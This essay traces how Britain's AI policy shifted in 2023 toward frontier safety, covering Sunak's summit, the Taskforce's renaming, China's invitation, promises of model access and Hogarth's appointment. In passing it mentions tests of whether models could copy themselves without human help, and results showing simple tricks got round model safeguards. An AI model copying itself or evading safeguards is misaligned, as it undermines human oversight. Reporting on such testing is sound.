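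Journalists and lawyers noticed the change at once but interpreted it differently. In *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, published in the *New Statesman* the day after the speech, Hayward (2023) compared the April and June descriptions of the Taskforce and concluded that Sunak had become more careful to acknowledge dangers while keeping the policy of light regulation. A week later, a client note from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), described a shift away from putting innovation first and towards greater regulation. Hayward's reading was more accurate, because the greater regulation never came.

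By September, safety had become the Taskforce's whole purpose. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", and said it had changed its name because better models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The report does not mention procurement or sovereign capability. The Taskforce's new partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. However, in the statement to the UK Parliament that reported the renaming, ministers still described the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI.

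The most alarming language came last, in Sunak's (2023) *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October. He quoted the whole of the 30 May statement on extinction and warned that, in the most unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He also announced a further £100 million for using AI to find treatments for incurable diseases, the same sum he had given the Taskforce.

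### What stayed the same

Sunak's position on regulation changed little during 2023. In March ministers wanted better evidence before they legislated and feared that haste would stifle innovation. In October Sunak made it "a point of principle" not to rush, for the same two reasons. A ministerial statement of 19 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records, acknowledged growing concern about frontier AI but kept to the white paper's approach. The government went a little further in February 2024, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. It expected every country to eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but proposed none of its own.

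The Institute was consistent with the white paper's reasoning but went beyond its plans. Ministers had said that they needed to understand foundation models before deciding how to regulate them, and the Institute was a way to do that. But the white paper's monitoring team would have helped regulators keep a list of risks. It would not have spent £100 million hiring researchers to examine unreleased models, and in April ministers still intended that money for something else.

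The government's change of course was therefore smaller than the word "U-turn" implies, so anyone who credits it to an individual has less to explain. Three things changed between April and September: the purpose of one fund, the subject on which Britain wanted to lead the world, and how openly the prime minister talked about catastrophe.

### Earlier signs

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a London summit, to be held by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues treat the proposal as the forerunner of Bletchley Park. The format was similar, but the proposed subject, the ethics of AI, was nearly the opposite of Bletchley's. The committee had considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, spoke of leading the world in AI's "ethical development", according to the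 UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018).

There is also little evidence that Downing Street took the idea from the Lords. When the UK government announced the summit in June 2023, it promised to build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and did not mention the Lords committee. Hosting a conference is an obvious ambition for a middle-sized country with good universities, so two groups could easily have thought of it separately.

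The British government paid little attention to severe AI risks before ChatGPT. Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed. His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 was mainly about growth, and the risks it discussed were mostly bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. Ritchie and colleagues point to a section at the end that proposed future work on potentially catastrophic dangers. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk noted that the government's AI white paper of March 2023 cited its research, including *The Malicious Use of AI*. Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, was one of that paper's 26 authors.

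These references give some support to the view that preparation mattered. Researchers had spent years making such ideas available to officials, so nobody had to introduce the subject from scratch in 2023. But one section of a strategy and some citations are weak evidence of influence, and after the 2021 passage appeared, more than a year went by without ministers spending £100 million on the subject.

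London's DeepMind gave ministers another reason to take an interest. The AI Now Institute, in a critical history of Britain's industrial policy for AI, describes the company as a symbol of both national success and dependence on American money. Ministers often boasted that Britain ranked third in the world for AI, but without DeepMind its share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers would have fallen from 7.2% to 1.9%. It also had only 1.4% of the world's computing capacity, which put it tenth, behind Italy and Russia. Britain therefore could not hope to lead by building the largest models. Convening other countries and testing other people's models were much cheaper, and DeepMind's presence made both more credible.

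Leaving the European Union had made ministers keen for Britain to lead in some field. Theresa May's government promised in 2017 that Britain would lead the world in the safe and ethical use of AI. In 2021 the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, saw a chance to "set the global path for digital regulation". Donelan began the white paper by citing the freedoms of Brexit, and officials used the same argument in June to explain why Britain should host the summit.

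Any prime minister in 2023 would have inherited this ambition, along with DeepMind. Both help to explain why Britain might want a summit, but not why it held one in 2023, because both had been there since at least 2017. The AI Now Institute blames long-standing habits for most of what it dislikes in British AI policy, but also says that weak institutions at the centre of government leave technology strategy dependent on "ministerial whim". If so, long-standing causes also help to explain why one minister's interests could matter so much.

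### The alarms of spring 2023

The obvious explanation for the change is the run of alarming news that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause later that month. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its dangers and said he partly regretted his life's work. The leaders of the G7 discussed AI in Hiroshima in the third week of May, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the statement on extinction. The trade magazine Verdict attributed Sunak's "hasty reversal" to the G7 talks and the statement. If that is right, almost any prime minister might have done the same.

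The statement of 30 May came too late to have started the change. Six days earlier, the UK government had already listed existential threats among the subjects of Sunak's talks with the AI companies. It had also given the Taskforce a part in shaping international approaches to safety, a role missing from the April announcement's spending plans. On 27 May, according to the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023), Sunak thought the white paper was already out of date, and his own MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit. The statement may still have hurried him or made the decision easier to defend. Officials cited it near the top of the summit announcement eight days after its release.

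GPT-4 and the pause letter have the opposite problem. They came early enough to explain the change of course, but ministers did not visibly react for some time. The white paper came out only two weeks after GPT-4, too soon to be rewritten, so its calm tone proves little. But on 24 April, almost six weeks after GPT-4's release, ministers were still announcing money for infrastructure and procurement. If the model changed their minds, it did so slowly, perhaps through conversations that left no public record.

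The first clear change in official wording therefore came between 24 April and 24 May. Hinton's resignation and the G7 meeting both happened in that month, but there were also changes of personnel. Chloe Smith took over as technology secretary while Donelan was on maternity leave, and Rajkumar had only joined the department in April. The order of the documents cannot show how much of the change came from the news and how much from the new people. The change was also incomplete. Two days after the meeting about existential threats, Sunak met the head of Google's parent company, and the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) is about growth and becoming a "science and technology superpower".

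The AI safety community produced some of the alarms, so it is also misleading to treat them as a rival to the community's influence. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organised the two public appeals, and saying that events persuaded Sunak may unintentionally give the community a good deal of credit. However, a company released GPT-4 for its own reasons, and Hinton's reputation rested on decades of work in mainstream AI.

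Yet public appeals can reach ministers without an adviser's help. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, used the pause letter in a Commons debate to argue that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In the Lords, Clement-Jones dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation". Some MPs also wanted a summit, so Sunak was under some pressure from Parliament regardless of who worked in his office. He could resist that pressure, since Collins and Clement-Jones both wanted regulation and neither got it.

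### Dates without names

Official documents show when the government's position changed much more clearly than who changed it, because they are published under ministers' names, whoever drafted them. In the Taskforce's progress report, Hogarth warned against letting AI companies mark "their own homework", and seven weeks later Sunak used the same image in his speech. Sunak's speechwriters may have borrowed it from Hogarth, Hogarth may have picked it up in Downing Street, or each may have independently used a very common British expression.

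Hogarth's report does name one person behind the policy. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher, and that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's safety efforts. Because Hogarth wrote this at the time, it is more useful than a later biography. But he was praising a colleague in a document meant to attract recruits, and he did not specify which decisions would have gone differently without Rajkumar.

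Historians face the same gap. The main scholarly account of these years, by Ritchie and colleagues, comes from inside the AI safety community. One of its two first authors, Markus Anderljung, had a part in the events it describes, as lead author of a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. The history cites that paper when it explains how the idea of frontier AI caught on, shortly before it describes the government renaming its Taskforce. Officials cannot have first found the word in that paper, because it came out in July, a month after the summit announcement had referred to "frontier systems".

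None of this makes the history factually unreliable, and its dates agree with the official texts, but its emphasis could mislead. By starting in 2012, Ritchie and colleagues make 2023 look like the year when ministers caught up with a long-standing concern. The AI Now Institute, which has its own disagreements with the technology industry, treats the story as one of industrial policy, which makes 2023 look like the latest in a series of bids for national prestige. The official documents are compatible with both accounts. Ritchie and colleagues had no official paper to cite for who suggested a summit to Sunak, so they relied on a journalist's report from 2024.

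## Participants' accounts of Sunak's decision

Ritchie and colleagues explain who suggested the summit by citing a 2024 Politico article about a meeting in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that day, and he announced the summit two weeks later. The published accounts disagree about who brought up the dangers of AI and who proposed the summit.

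If the executives asked Britain to hold a summit, any prime minister who met them would have heard the same request, though not all would have agreed to it. If Sunak already had a plan and raised the dangers himself, more depended on him and on whoever had briefed him.

### Four accounts of the meeting

Sunak gave a detailed account in May 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the three men came to tell him that their technology was improving so fast that it surprised even them, and that it would bring new dangers he would have to deal with while in office. Sunak thought about this overnight, and the next day he told his team, "We need to do something about this." He wanted a meeting of world leaders devoted to AI, with the companies there too because they were building it.

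TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives nearly the opposite account. The conversation began politely with what AI could do for the British economy, but Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. According to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

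Ritchie and colleagues summarise Politico's account, in which the executives discussed with Sunak how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

The UK government published its own account on the day. Officials wrote that Sunak and the executives had discussed existential threats, but did not say who raised them. They described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on AI safety, and did not mention a summit or access to unreleased models.

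These accounts can be partly reconciled. The executives may have come to deliver a warning and found that Sunak raised the subject first, in which case both sides could honestly remember raising it. The accounts of the summit's origin are harder to reconcile, because Britain can't have already been planning one if Sunak only thought of it that night. TIME attributes the question about the declaration to its two sources but gives no source for the invitation or the planning. The November date may be hindsight, since two weeks later officials were still saying only that the summit would be held that autumn.

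### Checking memories against dates

The declaration in TIME's account is the statement on extinction, which was published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, a report on his reaction to the statement, confirms the order, because in it Sunak tells broadcasters that he met the executives "last week".

Sunak might still have asked about the statement on 24 May if the three executives had already signed it and somebody had told Downing Street. But TIME's sources are at least as likely to have merged two events. Sunak himself encouraged the confusion on 30 May, when he said that the need to use AI safely was "why" he had met the executives and went straight on to reassure people worried by the statement. Eighteen months later, a person could easily remember the statement as coming before the meeting. The rest of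 TIME's account may be accurate, but the question about the statement is its weakest part.

Sunak's memory has slipped in small ways, as is normal after three years. He told Smith that, "from memory", the only other time the three executives had appeared together was at a Congressional hearing. He may have been thinking of a White House meeting earlier that May. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* lists Altman, Amodei and the heads of Microsoft and Google among the guests, but not Hassabis. Sunak also placed his demand for a summit within six months in "early '23", though by his own account he cannot have made it before 25 May.

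Sunak was already talking about risk the week before he met the executives, which is a bigger problem for this account. On 18 May he told reporters at the G7 in Japan that AI needed "guardrails", according to Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023), and he had discussed regulating it with other European leaders a few days earlier. The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) said his tone had hardened. But the threats it reported him discussing were lost jobs and disinformation, so the executives may still have persuaded him that the danger was much greater.

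Clarke (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, a profile for the *Observer*, reports that Clifford had already arranged for Sunak to meet Altman in 2022, shortly before Sunak became prime minister. Sunak saw an early version of ChatGPT and was impressed, but several sources told Clarke that he did not immediately grasp its significance and that the public reaction to its release surprised him. If they are right, meeting Altman was not enough to change Sunak's mind. Circumstances were very different by May 2023, when ChatGPT had been famous for six months and Hinton had just left Google.

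Among people who worked on the summit, Clifford gave the earliest detailed explanation of the decision, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He told MPs that Sunak decided on a summit "in the summer" because existing systems had surprised their creators and companies would release much more powerful ones in 2024. He did not mention the Downing Street meeting as the cause. But his point about surprised creators matches the first message Sunak says he heard from the executives, so Sunak did not invent that part of the story in 2026. This supports Sunak's account only modestly, because Clifford was working for him and many people were making the same point by then.

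The idea of a British summit was probably already being discussed, and the meeting probably persuaded Sunak to commit to it. Two weeks is very little time to conceive a summit, sound out the Americans and announce it. A House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit on AI as early as 2018, and the official account of the meeting presented Britain as a leader in international talks. If so, Sunak's account of his decision could be accurate even though others had thought of the idea first. None of the accounts identifies who proposed it to him.

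### Background and motives

Sunak was better prepared for the conversation than most politicians. He had worked in financial services for 14 years, partly investing in technology companies, and had taken a business degree at Stanford, in Silicon Valley. He told Smith that his time in California had made him think about AI before he took office.

Joe White, the government's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose extreme risks as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating the work of the G7 and other forums, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Many of the critics in the same article thought Sunak was courting technology companies, and some also thought the unpopular prime minister was trying to improve his image before an election. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament,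 said Sunak began to warn seriously about AI only after the open letter of March 2023.

In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, a sceptical commentary published on the day of the announcement, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote that claims about extinction had "jolted" Sunak into action. Neither he nor Tudorache was in a position to know what Sunak was thinking, and both seem to have inferred it from the order of events.

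Sunak may well have been alarmed by what he heard and also have seen an opportunity in it. The summit depended more on him if alarm was the stronger motive. Any prime minister looking for an international role after Brexit could have noticed that nobody else had taken the lead on AI safety, but fewer would have taken the executives' warning seriously enough to give their staff orders about it the next morning.

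### The timetable

Sunak told Smith that his proposal met "a little bit of pushback" inside government. Officials worried about assembling so many leaders and companies within six months for a global summit on a subject that had never had one. Sunak compared them to the civil servants in the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, who call a decision brave when they think it is foolish. He told the officials he would champion the summit himself and speak to other leaders.

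Sunak is the only source for this account, and politicians like to say they overruled timid officials, but other evidence makes it believable. The government brought in both of the summit's chief negotiators from outside. Clifford came from business, and Jonathan Black came from a university fellowship he held while on leave from the civil service. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that Sunak and the technology secretary had each given the summit a "massive amount of time".

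The organisers hurried because Clifford expected the next generation of models in 2024 and thought governments should meet before companies released them. Clifford admitted that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

Any prime minister could have overruled officials on this, but a less interested one would have had little reason to. A failed summit would have embarrassed the prime minister, and the G7 already offered a safe place to discuss AI. Another leader could reasonably have agreed to a British summit in the spring or summer of 2024. The November date therefore probably depended on Sunak more than the idea of a summit did.

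Sunak gave his negotiating team much of the credit. He said a prime minister can announce things and "make a few important phone calls", but that the team did the work of visiting governments and companies around the world. Smith remembered the team visiting Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. Sunak also said that nobody knows until a summit begins whether the agreements will come together. People seldom volunteer that their success was uncertain or that others did most of the work, so these remarks deserve more trust than the story about the nervous officials.

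### Biden and von der Leyen

According to Sunak, President Biden told him in Washington that Britain would be a great place for the first summit and that he would send his vice president. Public statements from the time fit this account reasonably well. During the same visit, Sunak announced at the White House, with Biden present, that the two had agreed to work together on AI safety, and Kamala Harris attended the summit in November. Sanchez Graells judged that Sunak's attempt to win Biden over had met with "limited success". That was too pessimistic about the summit but fair about British leadership in general, which the Americans never conceded.

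The White House had its own priorities. Biden's executive order dealt with bias and job losses as well as national security, and Harris's office helped get campaigners and independent researchers onto a guest list that seemed likely to favour industry. Harris gave her main speech away from the summit to get more press attention, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the summit to announce an American safety institute. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit".

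Biden's support was therefore real but required little of him. He gave a close ally some of his vice president's time and kept control of American policy, and he would probably have done the same for another British leader who asked. Sunak's relationship with him may have helped, but there is no sign that it changed what the White House was willing to give.

There is less evidence about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Sunak said she supported the summit from the beginning and did not describe having to persuade her. The European Union was finishing its own AI law and lost nothing by attending. Tudorache was dismissive, saying it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI "and then you do nothing about it".

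Sunak's diplomacy may have had more effect on the summit's language. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that, two weeks before the summit, he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Similar words appeared in the Bletchley Declaration. Another host might have asked for milder wording, especially one who was less worried about extreme risks or who did not want a subject that would distinguish the summit from the G7.

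Some observers were surprised that other countries let Britain lead. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called the summit "something of a coup" for Sunak and said few people would have bet on it at the height of the Brexit crisis. The school was not a neutral observer, because Black held his fellowship there. The Brexit crisis was also a low point several years earlier, and by June 2023 a British-led summit was much more likely because Biden was backing it.

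### The invitation to China

Sunak told Smith that leaving China out would have been the easiest course, and that he doubted most people would have "batted an eyelid". He discussed the question with Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. He argued that China was the other superpower developing the technology and that the risks would cross borders. Smith recalled that people in Washington and other capitals had questioned the invitation.

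The dispute over inviting China is well documented from the time. Ritchie and colleagues recount that hawks in the Conservative Party opposed an invitation, while Sunak's team thought that any agreement without China would mean much less. Nobody was sure that China would accept. It eventually sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister, as ITPro's otherwise critical *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* noted.

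The organisers reduced the drawbacks of inviting China by splitting the summit. China took part in the general discussions on the first day and in a ministers' meeting on the second, but not in the talks with companies about testing. Clifford had also spent part of the summer working with the Chinese government and taking part in unofficial talks, so Sunak's decision to invite China was not the only reason it signed.

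In his closing speech, Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China, that others had told him he would never get an agreement with it, and that both were wrong. China's signature proved the second group wrong, but not the people who objected to its presence whether it signed or not. If China had refused to sign, the decision to invite it would have looked much worse, although Sunak's reasons would have been just as good.

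Of the four decisions, the invitation to China is the best evidence that Sunak personally made a difference. He had an easy alternative, he faced opposition in his own party, and the public record from 2023 supports his later account. A more hawkish Conservative could have left China out with little protest. But even some Conservatives supported the invitation, including Aaron Bell, who told Clifford at the committee hearing that he thought it was sensible. Sunak also took care to consult the Americans, and he might have given way if they had firmly objected.

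Without the invitation to China, the summit would still have taken place, Britain could still have founded the Institute, and the testing agreement would have had the same members. But the United States and China would not have signed the same declaration, the result that most distinguished Bletchley from a meeting of allies.

### The promise of access to models

TIME reports that Sunak persuaded all three executives at the May meeting to let the Taskforce test their models before release, and that no other country had reached such an agreement with them. He announced the agreement on 12 June at London Tech Week. The companies and Downing Street had agreed on the phrase "early or priority access" but not on what it meant. British officials did not know whether they would get the models' weights or be able to run the models on secure government computers. The alternative was a link to the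 companies' own machines, which might let company employees watch the tests.

According to TIME, the government asked the companies for their models' weights, and they refused to consider it. The weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would invite the same request from others. Relations became strained. Officials then realised that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They still worried that the companies' employees might watch the tests. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

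Clifford gave MPs a different account. He said of the agreements with the same three companies that "we have not asked at this stage for full model weights", because the tests did not require them. He may have been describing only the position in November, after officials had dropped the request, and he did not become Sunak's representative until August. Or he may have been playing down an embarrassing episode. His testimony, though given within months of the events, is not necessarily more complete than a journalist's account published over a year later.

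He acknowledged that the promises were barely binding. The companies could "walk away from it tomorrow", he said of the November agreement on testing. They had committed to even less in May, because neither side had worked out the details. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said that two years earlier he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong". An executive with that doubt could still promise access, because the company could stop cooperating if it disliked the result.

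Sunak told Smith that he had won the companies' trust in large part by passing no new laws on AI and insisting that the Institute was not a regulator. If so, the companies cooperated partly because of a light-touch policy that many other Conservatives would have kept.

Another prime minister who asked for the same vague promise would therefore probably have got it. Knowing to ask was harder. Clifford told TIME for a 2024 profile that governments have established ways of talking to each other, but had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic until 2023. A prime minister who wanted investment or cheaper software for the health service could have used the same hour to ask for that. The AI Council's briefing already included the idea of testing models before deployment, so Sunak did not need to think of it himself. There is no public record of who advised him to raise it.

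### Sunak's later advisory posts

Sunak left office in July 2024 and later became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Former ministers needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before accepting such jobs. In its letter to him about Anthropic, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee called him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". It saw no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job, and concluded that nobody could reasonably regard the post as a reward. Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. He told the committee that he would give his fees to a charity he had founded with his wife.

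The committee's letter is an incomplete guide to Sunak's dealings with Anthropic. The Cabinet Office told the committee that agreements between the company and the government came after Sunak left office. That was true of the formal memorandum of February 2025. But in June 2023 Sunak had publicly announced Anthropic's promise of access to its models, and Clifford told MPs that November that officials were negotiating detailed agreements to carry it out. The committee mentioned neither the announcement nor the negotiations. The omission is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the Cabinet Office may have meant only signed agreements.

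None of this is a good reason to think that hopes of a job influenced Sunak in 2023. The posts matter more for how far to trust what he said afterwards. He described the May meeting to the committee as one roundtable and stressed that he had never met Anthropic alone, but he described the same meeting to Smith as the moment that led to the summit. Both descriptions can be accurate, but he emphasised what suited each occasion.

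His interview with Smith was also friendly. Smith had attended the summit, Microsoft was one of the companies that Sunak advised, and Smith praised "the vision that you had". They spoke shortly after Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. Sunak argued that governments needed a framework for such cases, starting with the kind of testing agreed at Bletchley. Six months earlier, he had told a Bloomberg columnist that the right thing was "not to regulate", as Olson (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*. By May 2026, Mythos had given him a new reason to present the summit as far-sighted.

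Self-interest does not fully explain Sunak's account, because TIME's version makes him look more perceptive. In that version, he raises the dangers while his guests talk about the economy. Sunak instead credits the executives with the warning, which is generous but also flatters a company that pays him. TIME's two sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge whether they had loyalties of their own. British officials sat beside Sunak, and any notes they took that day would be better evidence than either account.

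## The record of Ian Hogarth's appointment

Ian Hogarth's influence is easier to trace than Sunak's because the government published the Taskforce's purpose and budget eight weeks before it made him chair, and he wrote regular progress reports afterwards. At most, he could have been responsible for the differences between the original plan and the work those reports describe, and other people caused some of those differences.

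### An investor who warned about the race

Hogarth had argued for years that governments would have to take AI seriously. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, he predicted that AI would become the most important area of government policy. He expected states to compete over it as they had over oil and nuclear weapons, to support national champions and to block foreign takeovers. His main example was Google's purchase of DeepMind, which he thought British politicians might come to regret. He called nationalism a dangerous path and discussed how it might give way to cooperation, with AI treated as a global public good.

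Hogarth had spent nine months presenting the essay's argument to researchers, investors and politicians, and he thanked Matt Clifford, among others, for comments. Clifford called the essay "a must read" in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. So the two men knew each other's thinking five years before Clifford advised Sunak on the Taskforce.

In mid-April 2023, less than two weeks before ministers gave the Taskforce its money, the *Financial Times* published Hogarth's *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). By "God-like AI" he meant systems far more capable than people, which "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, 2023). He had recently signed the pause letter. He disclosed a small stake in Anthropic. He credited the company with having 42% of its team working on alignment (making AI do what people intend) in 2021, but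 thought it was caught in the same race as its rivals. He would no longer invest in companies that added to the race. He wanted significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into something like Cern, the European physics laboratory.

Hogarth also predicted in the essay that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments. Two months later he was working for the British government, which had changed course without one. Few people wrote down forecasts that spring, so this is useful evidence that a well-informed observer did not expect the change. It is only one man's opinion, though, and somebody trying to rouse his readers has a reason to sound gloomy.

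### What he gave up

Sky News counted more than 40 start-ups that Hogarth had invested in, while Tech Monitor put the number in AI alone at more than 50. When ministers announced his appointment, they said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. That description covers Anthropic, though none of the official statements about his conflicts of interest names a company.

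Hogarth explained the arrangement to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that he and Sarah Munby, the most senior official in the technology department, had gone through every investment he had made. He was doing the job unpaid, on top of his day job, and admitted there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to do it.

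The committee wanted the details made public. Munby (2023) replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore have to rely on her assurance that the arrangement was adequate. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, four months after ministers had promised that the measures would apply from the start of his role.

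These conditions also limited who could do the job. The chair had to know the industry well enough to be useful, which usually meant owning shares in it, and then had to sell those shares and work unpaid. Sunak would have had few substitutes if Hogarth had refused.

### How ministers chose him

No public document explains who suggested Hogarth or whom else ministers considered. The best evidence from the time is Sky News' *Sunak eyes Songkick founder to chair government's AI taskforce*, published on 11 June 2023. A Whitehall source told Sky that Hogarth had become the frontrunner "in recent days", and a government insider warned that the appointment could still fall through. Officially, the recruitment process was continuing. A week later the government announced his appointment and listed his qualifications, but did not explain how it had found him.

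Hogarth told the Lords committee that somebody had asked him, but didn't say who. According to a programme note for the BBC's *Can the UK be an AI superpower?*, it was the prime minister. This fits Hogarth's memory of being told, "You report to me and the Secretary of State", which only Sunak, as prime minister, could have said.

In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, technology minister Murray (2025) listed Hogarth's chairmanship as a direct ministerial appointment, which ministers can make without an open competition. But that entry describes a term that began in February 2025. Murray's list of appointments from before July 2024 omits Hogarth, though it covers only publicly available information. Sunak probably chose Hogarth directly in 2023 as well, given how quickly the appointment happened.

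Clifford is the most likely person to have suggested Hogarth. He was already advising on the Taskforce and had admired Hogarth's work since 2018. But Hogarth's annual report on AI was well known, and he had just published a much-discussed essay in a newspaper that ministers read, so several people in Downing Street could have thought of him without Clifford's help.

Sunak had already announced the summit when Sky's report appeared. The next day, although the Taskforce still had no chair, he publicly devoted its money to AI safety. Hogarth's appointment therefore came at the end of the change in policy and cannot have started it. His essay might have helped to alarm Downing Street in April, but there is no evidence that it did.

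The vacancy was lucky. In April ministers expected to name a chair later in the summer. If they had been ready to name one on 24 April, they would have picked somebody to develop national capability and bring AI into public services, and in June Sunak would have had to redirect or replace that person. Because the post was still vacant, he could choose a chair for the new purpose, and nothing suggests that anyone had planned this.

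Hogarth would have suited the original purpose too, because he had written at length about national AI capability and knew how to build companies. Ministers may have had him in mind from the start, so his appointment alone does not prove that they were looking for someone worried about extinction.

### A vaccine taskforce for AI

Ministers modelled Hogarth's taskforce on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, which Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had run, reporting directly to Boris Johnson. The theory was that an outsider who knew the industry, with a budget and the prime minister's support, could make decisions faster than a department. The UK government promised Hogarth the same "agility and delegated authority".

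Ministers had chosen the most flattering precedent available. Baroness Harding, one of the peers who questioned Hogarth, told him "I have been in your shoes". She had run NHS Test and Trace, another pandemic body led by someone from business, but one with a much worse reputation. Appointing an outsider and moving fast doesn't reliably work, so that model alone cannot explain the Taskforce's results.

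Hogarth's formal authority was also narrower than the announcement implied. The Frontier AI Taskforce was part of the technology department and followed the same Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules as the rest of the department. Munby remained its accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for its spending.

His informal access to Downing Street was more valuable. Sunak gave him Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Ilott became the Taskforce's director and managed its civil servants. Downing Street's data science team helped provide computing power. A chair who reported only to a department would have struggled to get either, so some of what Hogarth achieved depended on Sunak's continuing interest.

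On the day of his appointment, Hogarth asked AI specialists and safety researchers worldwide to get in touch through an online form. He could not compete on pay, since companies were offering some candidates ten times as much to stay, so he emphasised the mission and was flexible about terms. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. In October Hogarth thanked researchers around San Francisco who, without his knowledge, had been urging people they knew to join.

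The advisory board combined AI researchers with security officials, including the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, was the only member from outside AI research, security and the technology business. Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that Hogarth seemed to be hiring from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that he would add other members, but that start-ups had taught him "focus matters".

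### What the progress reports counted

Hogarth asked people to judge the Taskforce by its researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI.

| Date | Researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | – |
| September 2023 | 10 | 50 years | 6 |
| October 2023 | – | 150 years | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | More than 20 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | – | – |

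The growth was impressive by Whitehall's standards, but the measure overstates it. One professor with 15 years' experience counts as much as five engineers with three years each, and the reports give no method for counting part-time staff. The starting figure covered only the technology department, so it left out any specialists in the intelligence agencies. The total rose by 100 years in the seven weeks before the summit and by only 18 in the three months after it. In that time David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped to set up the research programme, returned to his university. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had recruited in October to study harm to society, also stepped back.

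The quality of the recruits is better evidence. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and was the Institute's chief technology officer by the following May. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recalled a conversation from July 2023, when he and Rajkumar were hiring together. A potential recruit told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director the following February. Hogarth had an interest in telling this story, but it suggests that at least one person in the field had expected weaker recruits.

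The Institute published its first test results in May 2024, which showed that even simple tricks could get round the safeguards of widely available models. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth announced an office in San Francisco and the release of Inspect, the Institute's testing software, for anyone to use. By November the Institute had examined 16 models, its director and chief technology officer reported in *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung). Its methods included automated questions, attacks by specialists, and trials of whether access to a model made novices better at harmful tasks.

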